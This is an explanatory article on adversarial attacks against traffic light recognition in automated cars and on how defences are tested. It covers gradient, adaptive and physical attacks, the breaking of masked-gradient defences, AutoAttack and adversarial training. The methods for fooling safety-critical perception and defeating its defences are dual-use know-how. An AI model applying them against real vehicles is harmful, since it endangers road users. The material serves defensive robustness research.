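# Defences against adversarial examples in traffic light recognition and how they are tested

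## How traffic lights are recognised and how the recognition can be attacked

Traffic light recognition is the task of finding the traffic lights in a camera image and identifying the state of each one. An automated car needs this information at every junction with signals, and current systems get it from neural networks, which are programs that learn the task from labelled images. These networks do well on ordinary images, but, as with image-recognition networks in general, someone can make them give a wrong answer by changing the image, often too slightly for the eye to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

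Engineers have tried many defences, including training the network on attacked images, smoothing the image before the network processes it, taking a vote over several video frames, altering the camera, and checking the answer against a map. Defences that stopped the attacks known at the time have often failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked, so the evidence for a defence depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

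Cars rely mainly on cameras to recognise traffic lights. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) usually add only supporting evidence for objects like these, which are small and whose meaning depends on colour. Unless the signal also broadcasts its state by radio, a car that misreads the colour may have no other sensor that can reveal the error.

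### From camera image to colour

Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, is a good example because its recogniser is public and researchers have attacked it several times. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes the recogniser of version 2.0, which starts from a map that stores each traffic light as an identifier and four corner points in world coordinates. The software uses the car's position to find the lights ahead and projects their corners into the camera image. The car has a telephoto camera for distant lights and a wide-angle camera for near ones, and the software uses the telephoto camera whenever all the lights fit in its view.

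The projected box can be far from the real light because the map, the camera calibration and the car's estimate of its own position all contain errors. Apollo therefore enlarges the box into a region of interest, in which a detector (a convolutional neural network) draws a tight box around each light. If the region contains more lights than the map lists, the software chooses among them by detection score, position and shape. If the detector finds nothing, the software sets the light's state to "unknown" and skips the remaining steps.

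A second network, the classifier, then assigns each box probabilities for red, yellow, green and black. The most probable class becomes the light's state only if its probability passes a threshold. Otherwise the output is black, so black can mean either an uncertain reading or an unlit signal.

The last step corrects the colour over time. The software outputs red and green readings unchanged and stores them. If the reading is black or unknown, it repeats the stored state, provided that state has been certain for a while. A yellow that follows a red is changed to red until a green appears, because yellow should come only after green. These rules handle flicker and brief lamp dropouts well. They also weaken some attacks, since Apollo may keep reporting red when an attacker only makes a red light read as black or yellow. They do not stop a confident false green, because in the procedure Apollo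 documents, one such frame is enough to change the output.

Papers differ on which detector Apollo uses. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as YOLO, a widely used family of fast one-pass detectors, while *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an Apollo pipeline that uses Faster R-CNN. The two papers may refer to different versions of Apollo. Either way, a result "against Apollo" applies to a particular version and part of the pipeline.

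If an attack makes a light vanish from the image, the car can still tell from the map that a light ought to be there, and slow down. But the map stores the light's position, not its current colour. *TLD-READY* (2024) points out that projection works only on streets where someone has already annotated both the position and the mounting height of the lights, and that such annotations are scarce. *aUToLights* (2023) adds that methods confined to map regions cope badly with new lights and large position errors.

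Many systems have no separate classifier. A single network finds the light and classifies its colour in one step, treating "red light" and "green light" as different kinds of object. In their survey *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023) found general-purpose detectors adapted in this way, as well as multi-stage systems and single networks designed specially for traffic lights. One of the multi-stage systems used a modified YOLO to find lights as small as 3 by 10 pixels and a small six-layer network to classify their colour. Autoware, another open driving platform, also keeps the classifier separate. According to Autoware's *traffic light classifier*, users can choose between a neural network and a simple filter on hue and saturation, and the software changes the result to "unknown" when strong backlight raises the region's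 brightness above a set limit.

The design affects what an attacker has to achieve. When one network detects the light and a second classifies its colour, a colour attack must leave the detector working, because a light without a box never reaches the classifier. Yan and colleagues had to check for this, since interference strong enough to alter the colour could also stop the detector from finding the light. In a one-step system, the same network outputs the box and the colour, so the attacker has to change the colour while preserving the box. An experiment that tests only a classifier on neatly cropped lights omits this difficulty and makes the attacker's job look easier than it is on a road.

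### How much change counts as small

An attacker who can alter an image without limit can paint the red lamp green, which does not test the network. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the changed image x′ may be from the original x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual measures of this distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

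The maximum-change measure (L∞) is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital image. The Euclidean measure (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The changed-pixel measure (L0) counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

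These measures can disagree sharply. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 and is hard to see. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same distance, about 1.73, but the dot is easy to see. The two changes differ greatly by the other two measures, since the first alters all 1,024 pixels by about 0.03 and the second alters one pixel by 1. A defence that works well under one budget may give no protection under another. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no measure matches human perception.

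### Why small changes can be enough

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier far simpler than any real one. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 crop by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means green and a negative total means red. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average absolute value of 0.01.

The attacker may move each value by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The best use of that budget is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, so that each change pushes the score towards green. The total shift is the budget times the average weight times the number of inputs:

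0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic curve, it gives a red light with a score of −0.5 a 38% probability of being green. The attack raises the score to 0.46 and the probability to 61%. A red light that starts at −3 is still classified as red. The attack can add at most 0.96 to the score, and it may add less because a value already at 0 or 1 cannot move further in that direction, and a bright lamp may have many such values.

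Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel out. The score then typically shifts by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than under the attack. A classifier can therefore cope with rain, grain and sensor noise but still fail when an attacker chooses a change of the same size.

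Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument as the main reason deep networks have adversarial examples. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The argument has not held up well as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the direction of attack crosses more boundaries between regions than a random direction does. The sum above is still correct for a linear classifier, and it gives a sense of how thousands of tiny changes can add up in a deep network.

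### The basic attacks

In a deep network no single list of weights tells the attacker which way to push each value. The gradient does that job. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output of a network with parameters θ on image x departs from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the whole budget at once:

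x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear red-green classifier, this is the attack worked out above. It caused a network trained to read handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images at a large budget of 0.25, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. These results suggest that a confidence threshold such as Apollo's is weak protection by itself.

The formula pushes the network away from the correct label, but not towards any particular wrong one. An attacker who wants a red light to be classified as green uses a targeted version, which computes the loss for the label "green" and takes a step that reduces it. The difference is large for traffic lights, because an untargeted attack on a red light counts as a success even if the output is yellow or black, and neither of those means "go".

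One large step is a crude way to search. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), relays a finding that the method's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. A sixteenfold increase bought the attacker very little. *Projected gradient descent* uses the budget better by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

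xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step takes it outside the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack several times. To test whether these restarts matter, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are informative, and some defences make them uninformative. Projected gradient descent has nonetheless become the standard benchmark attack, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

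Four other attacks recur in work on traffic lights. The *Carlini-Wagner attack* searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, with no budget fixed in advance. The size of that change can then be compared across networks. The *boundary attack* starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves in random steps towards the original, rejecting any step that would restore the right answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it for cases where the attacker sees only the final decision. A *spatial attack* rotates, shifts or warps the image slightly without altering its colours, so a per-pixel budget describes it poorly. The *one-pixel attack* limits the change to one pixel, the smallest possible changed-pixel budget, and searches for a position and colour that change the answer.

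### What the attacker knows and can reach

The gradient methods need white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the network's outputs or work on a substitute. Carlini and Wagner still regard white-box access as a realistic assumption, since an attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), this works because networks trained on similar data tend to share adversarial examples even when their structures differ. For attacks on cars, Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who never touches the victim's vehicle but obtains another of the same model and practises on it.

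Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues used small photographs of ten kinds of object to train one network to resist attack. It classified 46% of them correctly under their strongest white-box attack and over 64% under black-box attacks. A defence tested only with black-box attacks therefore tends to look better than it is. The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the network. An attack designed to defeat a particular defence is called adaptive.

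Attacks can also be either digital or physical. A digital attack edits pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so on the road the attacker would need access to the car's computer. Researchers mainly use digital attacks for measurement, because they give exact control over every pixel. A physical attack changes what the camera records, for instance with a printed patch beside the light or a laser aimed at the lens. It has to keep working as the car approaches and the light gets larger in the image, and the attacker cannot compute a new pattern for every frame. Strong digital results therefore do not show that a physical attack is possible, and a defence against faint pixel changes may not help against a bright patch.

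### How lights differ from signs

Much of the research on physical attacks concerns traffic signs and only partly applies to traffic lights. A sign is a painted surface that an attacker can cover with stickers or replace with a printed copy. Traffic lights are harder to reach, and putting stickers on the lamps is impractical, so Pavlitska and colleagues placed their printed patches underneath the lights, where posters often hang. Ink beside a lamp does not change the lamp's colour, because the lamp emits its own light, but light aimed at the lamp or into the camera can change the colour that the camera records.

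Unlike a sign, a traffic light changes state every minute or so, so an adversarial patch left in place has to cause the error the attacker wants when the light is red and have no conspicuous effect when it is green.

Traffic lights also fill very few pixels. The average box measures 11 by 23 pixels in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, recorded in California, and 16 by 51 in the German DriveU set. An 11 by 23 crop has 759 inputs, so with the weights of the linear example, the same budget would move the score by only 0.24. But a classifier that has to tell colours apart from so few values will probably have learned larger weights, which increase the effect of the same perturbation, so small lights are not necessarily safer. The small size also leaves the defender little detail, besides the lit lamp and its position, for checking the classifier's answer.

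### Two errors with different consequences

If a red light is recognised as green, the car may drive into cross traffic. The opposite error makes the car stop when it should go, which Yan and colleagues say traps the vehicle and perhaps causes a traffic jam. Stopping abruptly can also be dangerous, and they cite US figures in which rear-end crashes are the most common type of collision. Most researchers still treat recognising red as green as the worse error. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) presents a method for working out which light governs which lane. The method is deliberately biased towards assigning too many lights, because an extra one at worst stops the car at a green light.

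A single accuracy figure can hide the more dangerous error, reporting a forbidden manoeuvre as permitted, even without an attack. In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested networks that look at a junction and decide whether the signals permit each possible manoeuvre. One standard network, ResNet-18, was right about 90% of the time, but it reported 32% of forbidden manoeuvres as permitted and only 3% of permitted ones as forbidden. The best network tested, their own, had rates of 14% and 4%. Some of these errors come from matching the wrong light to a manoeuvre rather than misreading a colour, so the rates don't strictly measure how often red is read as green. They are still a reason to count the two kinds of error separately when a defence is reported to raise accuracy under attack.

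## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

A test of a defence usually produces three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Its denominator is the whole test set, so an image the network got wrong before any attack also counts as wrong. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the network gives the output the attacker wanted. The denominator for this rate varies between papers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in their testing guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that many papers require the network to have classified the original image correctly, while others do not.

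### Which images and which errors count

The choice can decide whether a defence seems to work. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 100 red lights. The undefended one gets 90 right, and an attack turns 45 of those into errors. The defended one gets only 60 right, and the attack turns 30 of those into errors.

| Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
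| Robust accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| New errors as a share of images first classified correctly | 50% | 50% |
| New errors as a share of all images | 45% | 30% |
| All errors as a share of all images | 55% | 70% |

A paper could report any of the three lower rows as "attack success rate". One shows the defence having no effect, another shows it helping, and the last shows it doing harm. The last matches the outcome on the road, where the defended car misreads more lights. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator and the clean accuracy.

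Tests should count refusals separately, because a classifier that answered "unknown" to every image would be useless even though it would never report a red light as green. For defences that can reject images, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve showing how many ordinary images the defence rejects at each threshold.

The direction of the colour errors matters as well. Suppose two defended classifiers each face 100 attacked red lights and 100 attacked green ones, and each makes 30 errors, for a robust accuracy of 85%. The first classifies 2 red lights as green, 8 red lights as yellow and 20 green lights as red. The second classifies 18 red lights as green, 2 red lights as yellow and 10 green lights as red. Their red-to-green error rates are therefore 2% and 18%. An untargeted attack will not measure this rate properly, so testers need a second attack that tries to make the classifier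 label red lights as green.

### How little a small test can establish

Physical experiments with traffic lights take time, and some have only a dozen or so trials. If an attack succeeds 3 times in 15, the observed rate is 20%, but the rate over many more trials could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range for it. With p the observed share, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

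[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For p = 0.2 and n = 15, the Wilson interval has a centre of 26.1% and a half-width of 19.1 points, so it runs from about 7% to 45%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), suits small samples badly because it can give impossible values, here a lower limit just below zero. With 30 successes in 150 trials, the Wilson interval narrows to between 14% and 27%. An attack that fails in all 15 trials could still have a true success rate of 20%.

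Comparisons between results with and without a defence are even weaker evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds in 9 of 15 trials without the defence and 3 of 15 with it. If the defence had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). All these calculations also assume independent trials, but fifteen consecutive frames of the same light are close to being one trial.

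More trials reduce only sampling error. If the attack is weak, a test on a million images gives a precise measure of how well the defence resists that attack, but does not show how well it would resist a stronger one.

### Why a fixed attack overstates a defence

The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Testers usually cannot check every permitted change. They search for a harmful one with an attack, and if the search fails they count the image as robust. The result is an upper limit, which a better search can lower and never raise. (Certified bounds avoid the problem by proving that no harmful change exists, though usually only for very small budgets.)

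A fixed attack is a search designed for other networks, so it may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to security, such as an unsuitable step size. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers generated anew for each image.

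Mixup inference, one of the defences examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. It blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores over several blends. The underlying network had a robust accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With blending added, robust accuracy was 63.4% against a fixed attack and about 57% against an attack that its developers had adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole blending procedure and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, which cut the defence's gain over the underlying network from 21 points to 1.4.

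### Building the adaptive attack

The tester first writes down every step between the camera image and the final answer. A traffic light system might reduce the number of colour levels in each frame, pass the result to a classifier, and report the colour that wins a vote over five frames. An attack computed on the classifier alone might find changes that the colour reduction removes, or changes that work in only two frames and don't affect the result of the vote. The attacker therefore has to treat the three parts as one function. Reading the code helps, because the program may differ from its description. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence, which combined several networks through an error-correcting code, took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting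 points. Accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Next comes the loss, the quantity that the attack tries to increase. It has to cover every component that could stop the attack. For the imagined system, let mₜ be the classifier's score for green in frame t minus its highest score for any other colour, computed after the colour reduction. A natural loss is the sum of mₜ over the five frames. But that sum can grow by making one frame overwhelmingly green while the other four stay red. Capping each term at a small positive value κ removes the incentive:

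L = Σₜ min( mₜ, κ )

Once a frame is safely classified as green, the attacker can raise L only by working on the other frames. Three green frames are enough to win the vote, so the attacker can also leave out the two hardest frames.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several published tests. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. The original adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class that the network outputs. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, steered the classifier to it, and then raised that class's detector score. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence. They saw nothing else wrong with the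 original test and had at first expected the defence to hold.

To evade a detector that looks for unnatural scores, an attacker needs a different loss. One such detector rejected images whose scores changed too much when it added random noise, and it reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took a genuine image of another class and altered the attacked image until the network gave both nearly the same scores. The detector then caught 17% of the attacked images, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise. The equivalent attack on traffic light recognition would alter an image of a red light until its scores nearly matched those of a real green one.

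The loss can be simple. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. They averaged the networks' probabilities and attacked the average. This loss is inconsistent, since the vote needs only two networks to agree, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%. The researchers recommend trying the simple attack first, partly because its failures are easier to diagnose.

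The attacker then optimises the loss, usually with projected gradient descent, and has to confirm that the search has gone far enough. One defence, which trained several networks to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, but it had been tested with attacks of only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 gave 20%, and 250 steps gave 10%, after which further steps made no difference. Three repeats from different starting points brought it to 7%. Another attack, which like the boundary attack works back from a misclassified image, reduced it to 0%. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate does not rise, and using at least ten random starting points.

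### When the gradient gives no useful direction

Many defences fail because of gradient masking. A gradient attack uses the network's gradient to find a small change to the image that raises the loss, and a defence can destroy that information without removing the images that fool the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. The defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that each gradient belongs to a different version of the network. Or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

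Masking can often be detected from a paper's own results. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that does better points to a fault in the white-box one. This happened with thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros). Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its own paper but only 67% under a black-box attack using examples transferred from another network.

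An even simpler check is to give the attacker an unlimited budget, since an attacker who may change anything should always succeed. With a maximum change of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so a classifier for ten equally common classes should be right at most 10% of the time. The error-correcting defence had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. The paper that proposed it had cited the same falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The problem persists in newer work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks that read ballots, reports one attack that still left 16% accuracy at the maximum budget of 255/255.

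Athalye and colleagues list three more signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate. Tramèr and colleagues add another, which is that an adaptive attack does hardly better than a fixed one, as happened with mixup inference on an adversarially trained network. These signs can miss a problem, as with the class detectors described above, which showed no obvious masking even though there was a fault in the loss function.

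### Approximating a step that has no gradient

Colour-depth reduction, a common preprocessing defence, can hide the gradient from an attacker and still amplify the attacker's changes. Suppose it rounds each colour value to the nearest of eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 4/7, or 0.571. The gradient there is zero, so it can't guide an attack. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can lower 0.52 to 0.489, which rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. The rounding turns a change of 0.031 into one of 0.143, over four times as large, which makes this pixel more useful to the attacker.

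Athalye and colleagues get round the zero slope with *backward pass differentiable approximation*. They run the image forward through the real defence, rounding included. When they work backwards to find the gradient, they replace the rounding step g with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If g(x) is close to x, as in most preprocessing, the replacement can be the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. For a classifier f the gradient of the whole system is then approximately the gradient of f alone, taken at the processed image:

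∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the replacement in the forward pass as well works far worse or not at all, because the attacker is then optimising against an altered system instead of the real one.

With this method, Athalye and colleagues broke colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression on ImageNet. The paper that proposed these defences, along with three other preprocessing steps, had reported over 60% accuracy for the best of the five. Some of the steps were random, so the attack on those also averaged over the random choices. Accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack produced the randomly chosen target label every time. The identity function approximates thermometer encoding poorly, so they replaced the encoding's hard steps with ramps. Accuracy fell from 80%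 to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

Attacks that use approximate gradients do not defeat every defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One, called Hyperprior, did well against attacks using its own gradients but failed against attacks using approximate ones. Another, designed to produce more realistic reconstructions, kept most of its accuracy under the same tests. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using the approximation on functions that are far from smooth.

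### Averaging over random choices

Some defences make a random choice each time they process an image, for instance by resizing it or switching off part of the network. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over n draws of the defence's randomness r:

∇ₓ E[ fᵣ(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

The method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for an image that works against most of the defence's random choices rather than just one. A few random draws may be enough: for a defence that randomly switched off neurons, Athalye and colleagues found that 10 per step reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The paper proposing another defence, based on random resizing and padding, had described an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the network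 originally classified correctly. Averaging over the choices reduced that accuracy to zero, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

If a defence has both a random part and a step without a gradient, an attacker needs to average over the randomness and replace that step with one that has a gradient. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues first replaced this whole process with the identity function, which left 35% accuracy, consistent with the original paper's result. When they also averaged over 40 random deletions at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 15%.

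Mixup Inference averaged finished attacks instead of averaging gradients during the search. Averaging several failed attacks usually produces another failed attack.

### Two counts of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof, although one of the nine was proposed as a way of studying adversarial examples rather than as a defence. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks overcame six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the nearest one that a trained generator can produce, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences without masking were both forms of adversarial training, and their original claims held. One kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at a budget of 0.015.

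Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They selected 13 defences from three leading conferences and, using existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one under attack to well below the published figure, often to the level of an undefended network. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other tests used newly designed attacks that had weaknesses, such as the poorly chosen loss in the test of the class detectors. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences in general would fail. It does show that a defence may not be robust even if its paper reports testing it with an adaptive attack.

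Combining a defence with adversarial training can leave a network weaker than adversarial training alone. This happened with thermometer encoding and with ME-Net, where accuracy under attack was 32% with both and more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The worst case was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network using it fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training depends on finding strong adversarial examples. If the added defence makes the training attack fail, the network learns from weak examples and has no protection against strong ones.

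### What AutoAttack standardises

Few researchers have time to design an attack for every defence they want to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks whose settings the user does not choose. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

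The two gradient attacks start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls, so nobody has to guess the step size. They differ in their loss. The usual cross-entropy loss has a gradient that can vanish when the network is very confident, a weakness that also figured in the breaking of defensive distillation. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can reduce the computed gradient to zero. The second loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another, so that the scale cancels:

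DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. One defended network with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 41.2% under an attack that used a targeted form of this loss.

Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10 points. These results are a strong argument for running the package, though Croce and Hein call it a minimal test.

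An attack tailored to a defence can reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, while a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%, although the two teams may not have used identical networks. Of the four defences both teams tested, the tailored attacks completely broke two that AutoAttack only partly broke. AutoAttack also does not apply directly to defences that reject images. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes another problem, which affects tests of random defences. AutoAttack prints an easily missed warning and suggests its randomised version, but that version contains only gradient attacks and can fail when gradients are masked.

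Testers have to modify AutoAttack for a classifier whose only classes are red, yellow and green. One of its components uses the targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen class, and the denominator of that form includes the fourth-highest score. A three-class classifier has no fourth score, so testers have to change that component, and their result is no longer standard AutoAttack. Apollo's classifier has black as a fourth class, so the standard version can run on it. However, the package attacks single images and counts any wrong colour as a success, so it doesn't test a vote over frames or the red-to-green error specifically.

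### Current practice

AutoAttack has nevertheless become the norm. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with it an "unwritten rule", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended networks. To keep the ranking reliable, *RobustBench* (2020) excluded networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices and networks that run an optimisation loop for each image. These rules exclude many preprocessing defences, so their absence from the ranking does not show whether they are strong or weak.

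Some recent papers also run the older checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) confirms for its own defence that more steps and larger budgets make attacks more successful, and that the black-box part of AutoAttack is weaker than the white-box parts. These results make it less likely that the defence relies on masking, but they do not replace an attack designed for that defence.

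*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on robustness testing, finds no common procedure that handles deterministic, random and multi-input systems together. *Position* (2025), which argues that the study of attacks on language models has stalled, says that progress has been slow even on small image changes, often because of weak testing.

Automation may eventually reduce the work of tailoring tests to each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the real implementations, while another succeeded on only 13% of them but 75% of a set rewritten for teaching. These results are from March 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. A more basic obstacle to independent testing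 is that published code often cannot be run. The benchmark's team narrowed the literature to 211 varied defence papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

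## Adversarial training and distillation on a simulated traffic light classifier

Wan, Han, Li and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first tests of defences for traffic light classifiers in *Effects of and Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on a Traffic Light Classification CNN*. They tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack, and defensive distillation, which trains it on the output probabilities of an earlier network. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of only one kind of attack, and distillation did not lower any. Distillation's failure was predictable, because Carlini and Wagner had broken the method in 2016. The result for adversarial training is harder to interpret and is probably a poor guide to what the method can do.

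### The 2020 experiment

Two later papers describe the study. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the classifiers were VGG networks, a widely used convolutional design, trained on 477 synthetic images from the CARLA driving simulator to distinguish red, yellow and green lights. Wan and colleagues attacked them with the boundary, spatial, one-pixel and Carlini-Wagner attacks, computing a separate small change for each image. The experiment did not include a detector or real photographs.

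Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, summarise the results for the defences. They mention only the spatial and Carlini-Wagner attacks in this part of the study, which makes four combinations:

| Defence | Spatial attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate fell | No fall |
| Defensive distillation | No fall | No fall |

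Neither paper gives the success rates, with or without a defence, or the classifiers' clean accuracy, so these summaries don't show whether the one improvement is large or trivial.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

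min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part takes one image x with correct label y and finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part averages this worst loss over the training images and adjusts θ to reduce it. In practice, the program alternates between the two parts. It attacks each image in a small batch using the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels. It attacks the next batch from scratch because the update has changed the network and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

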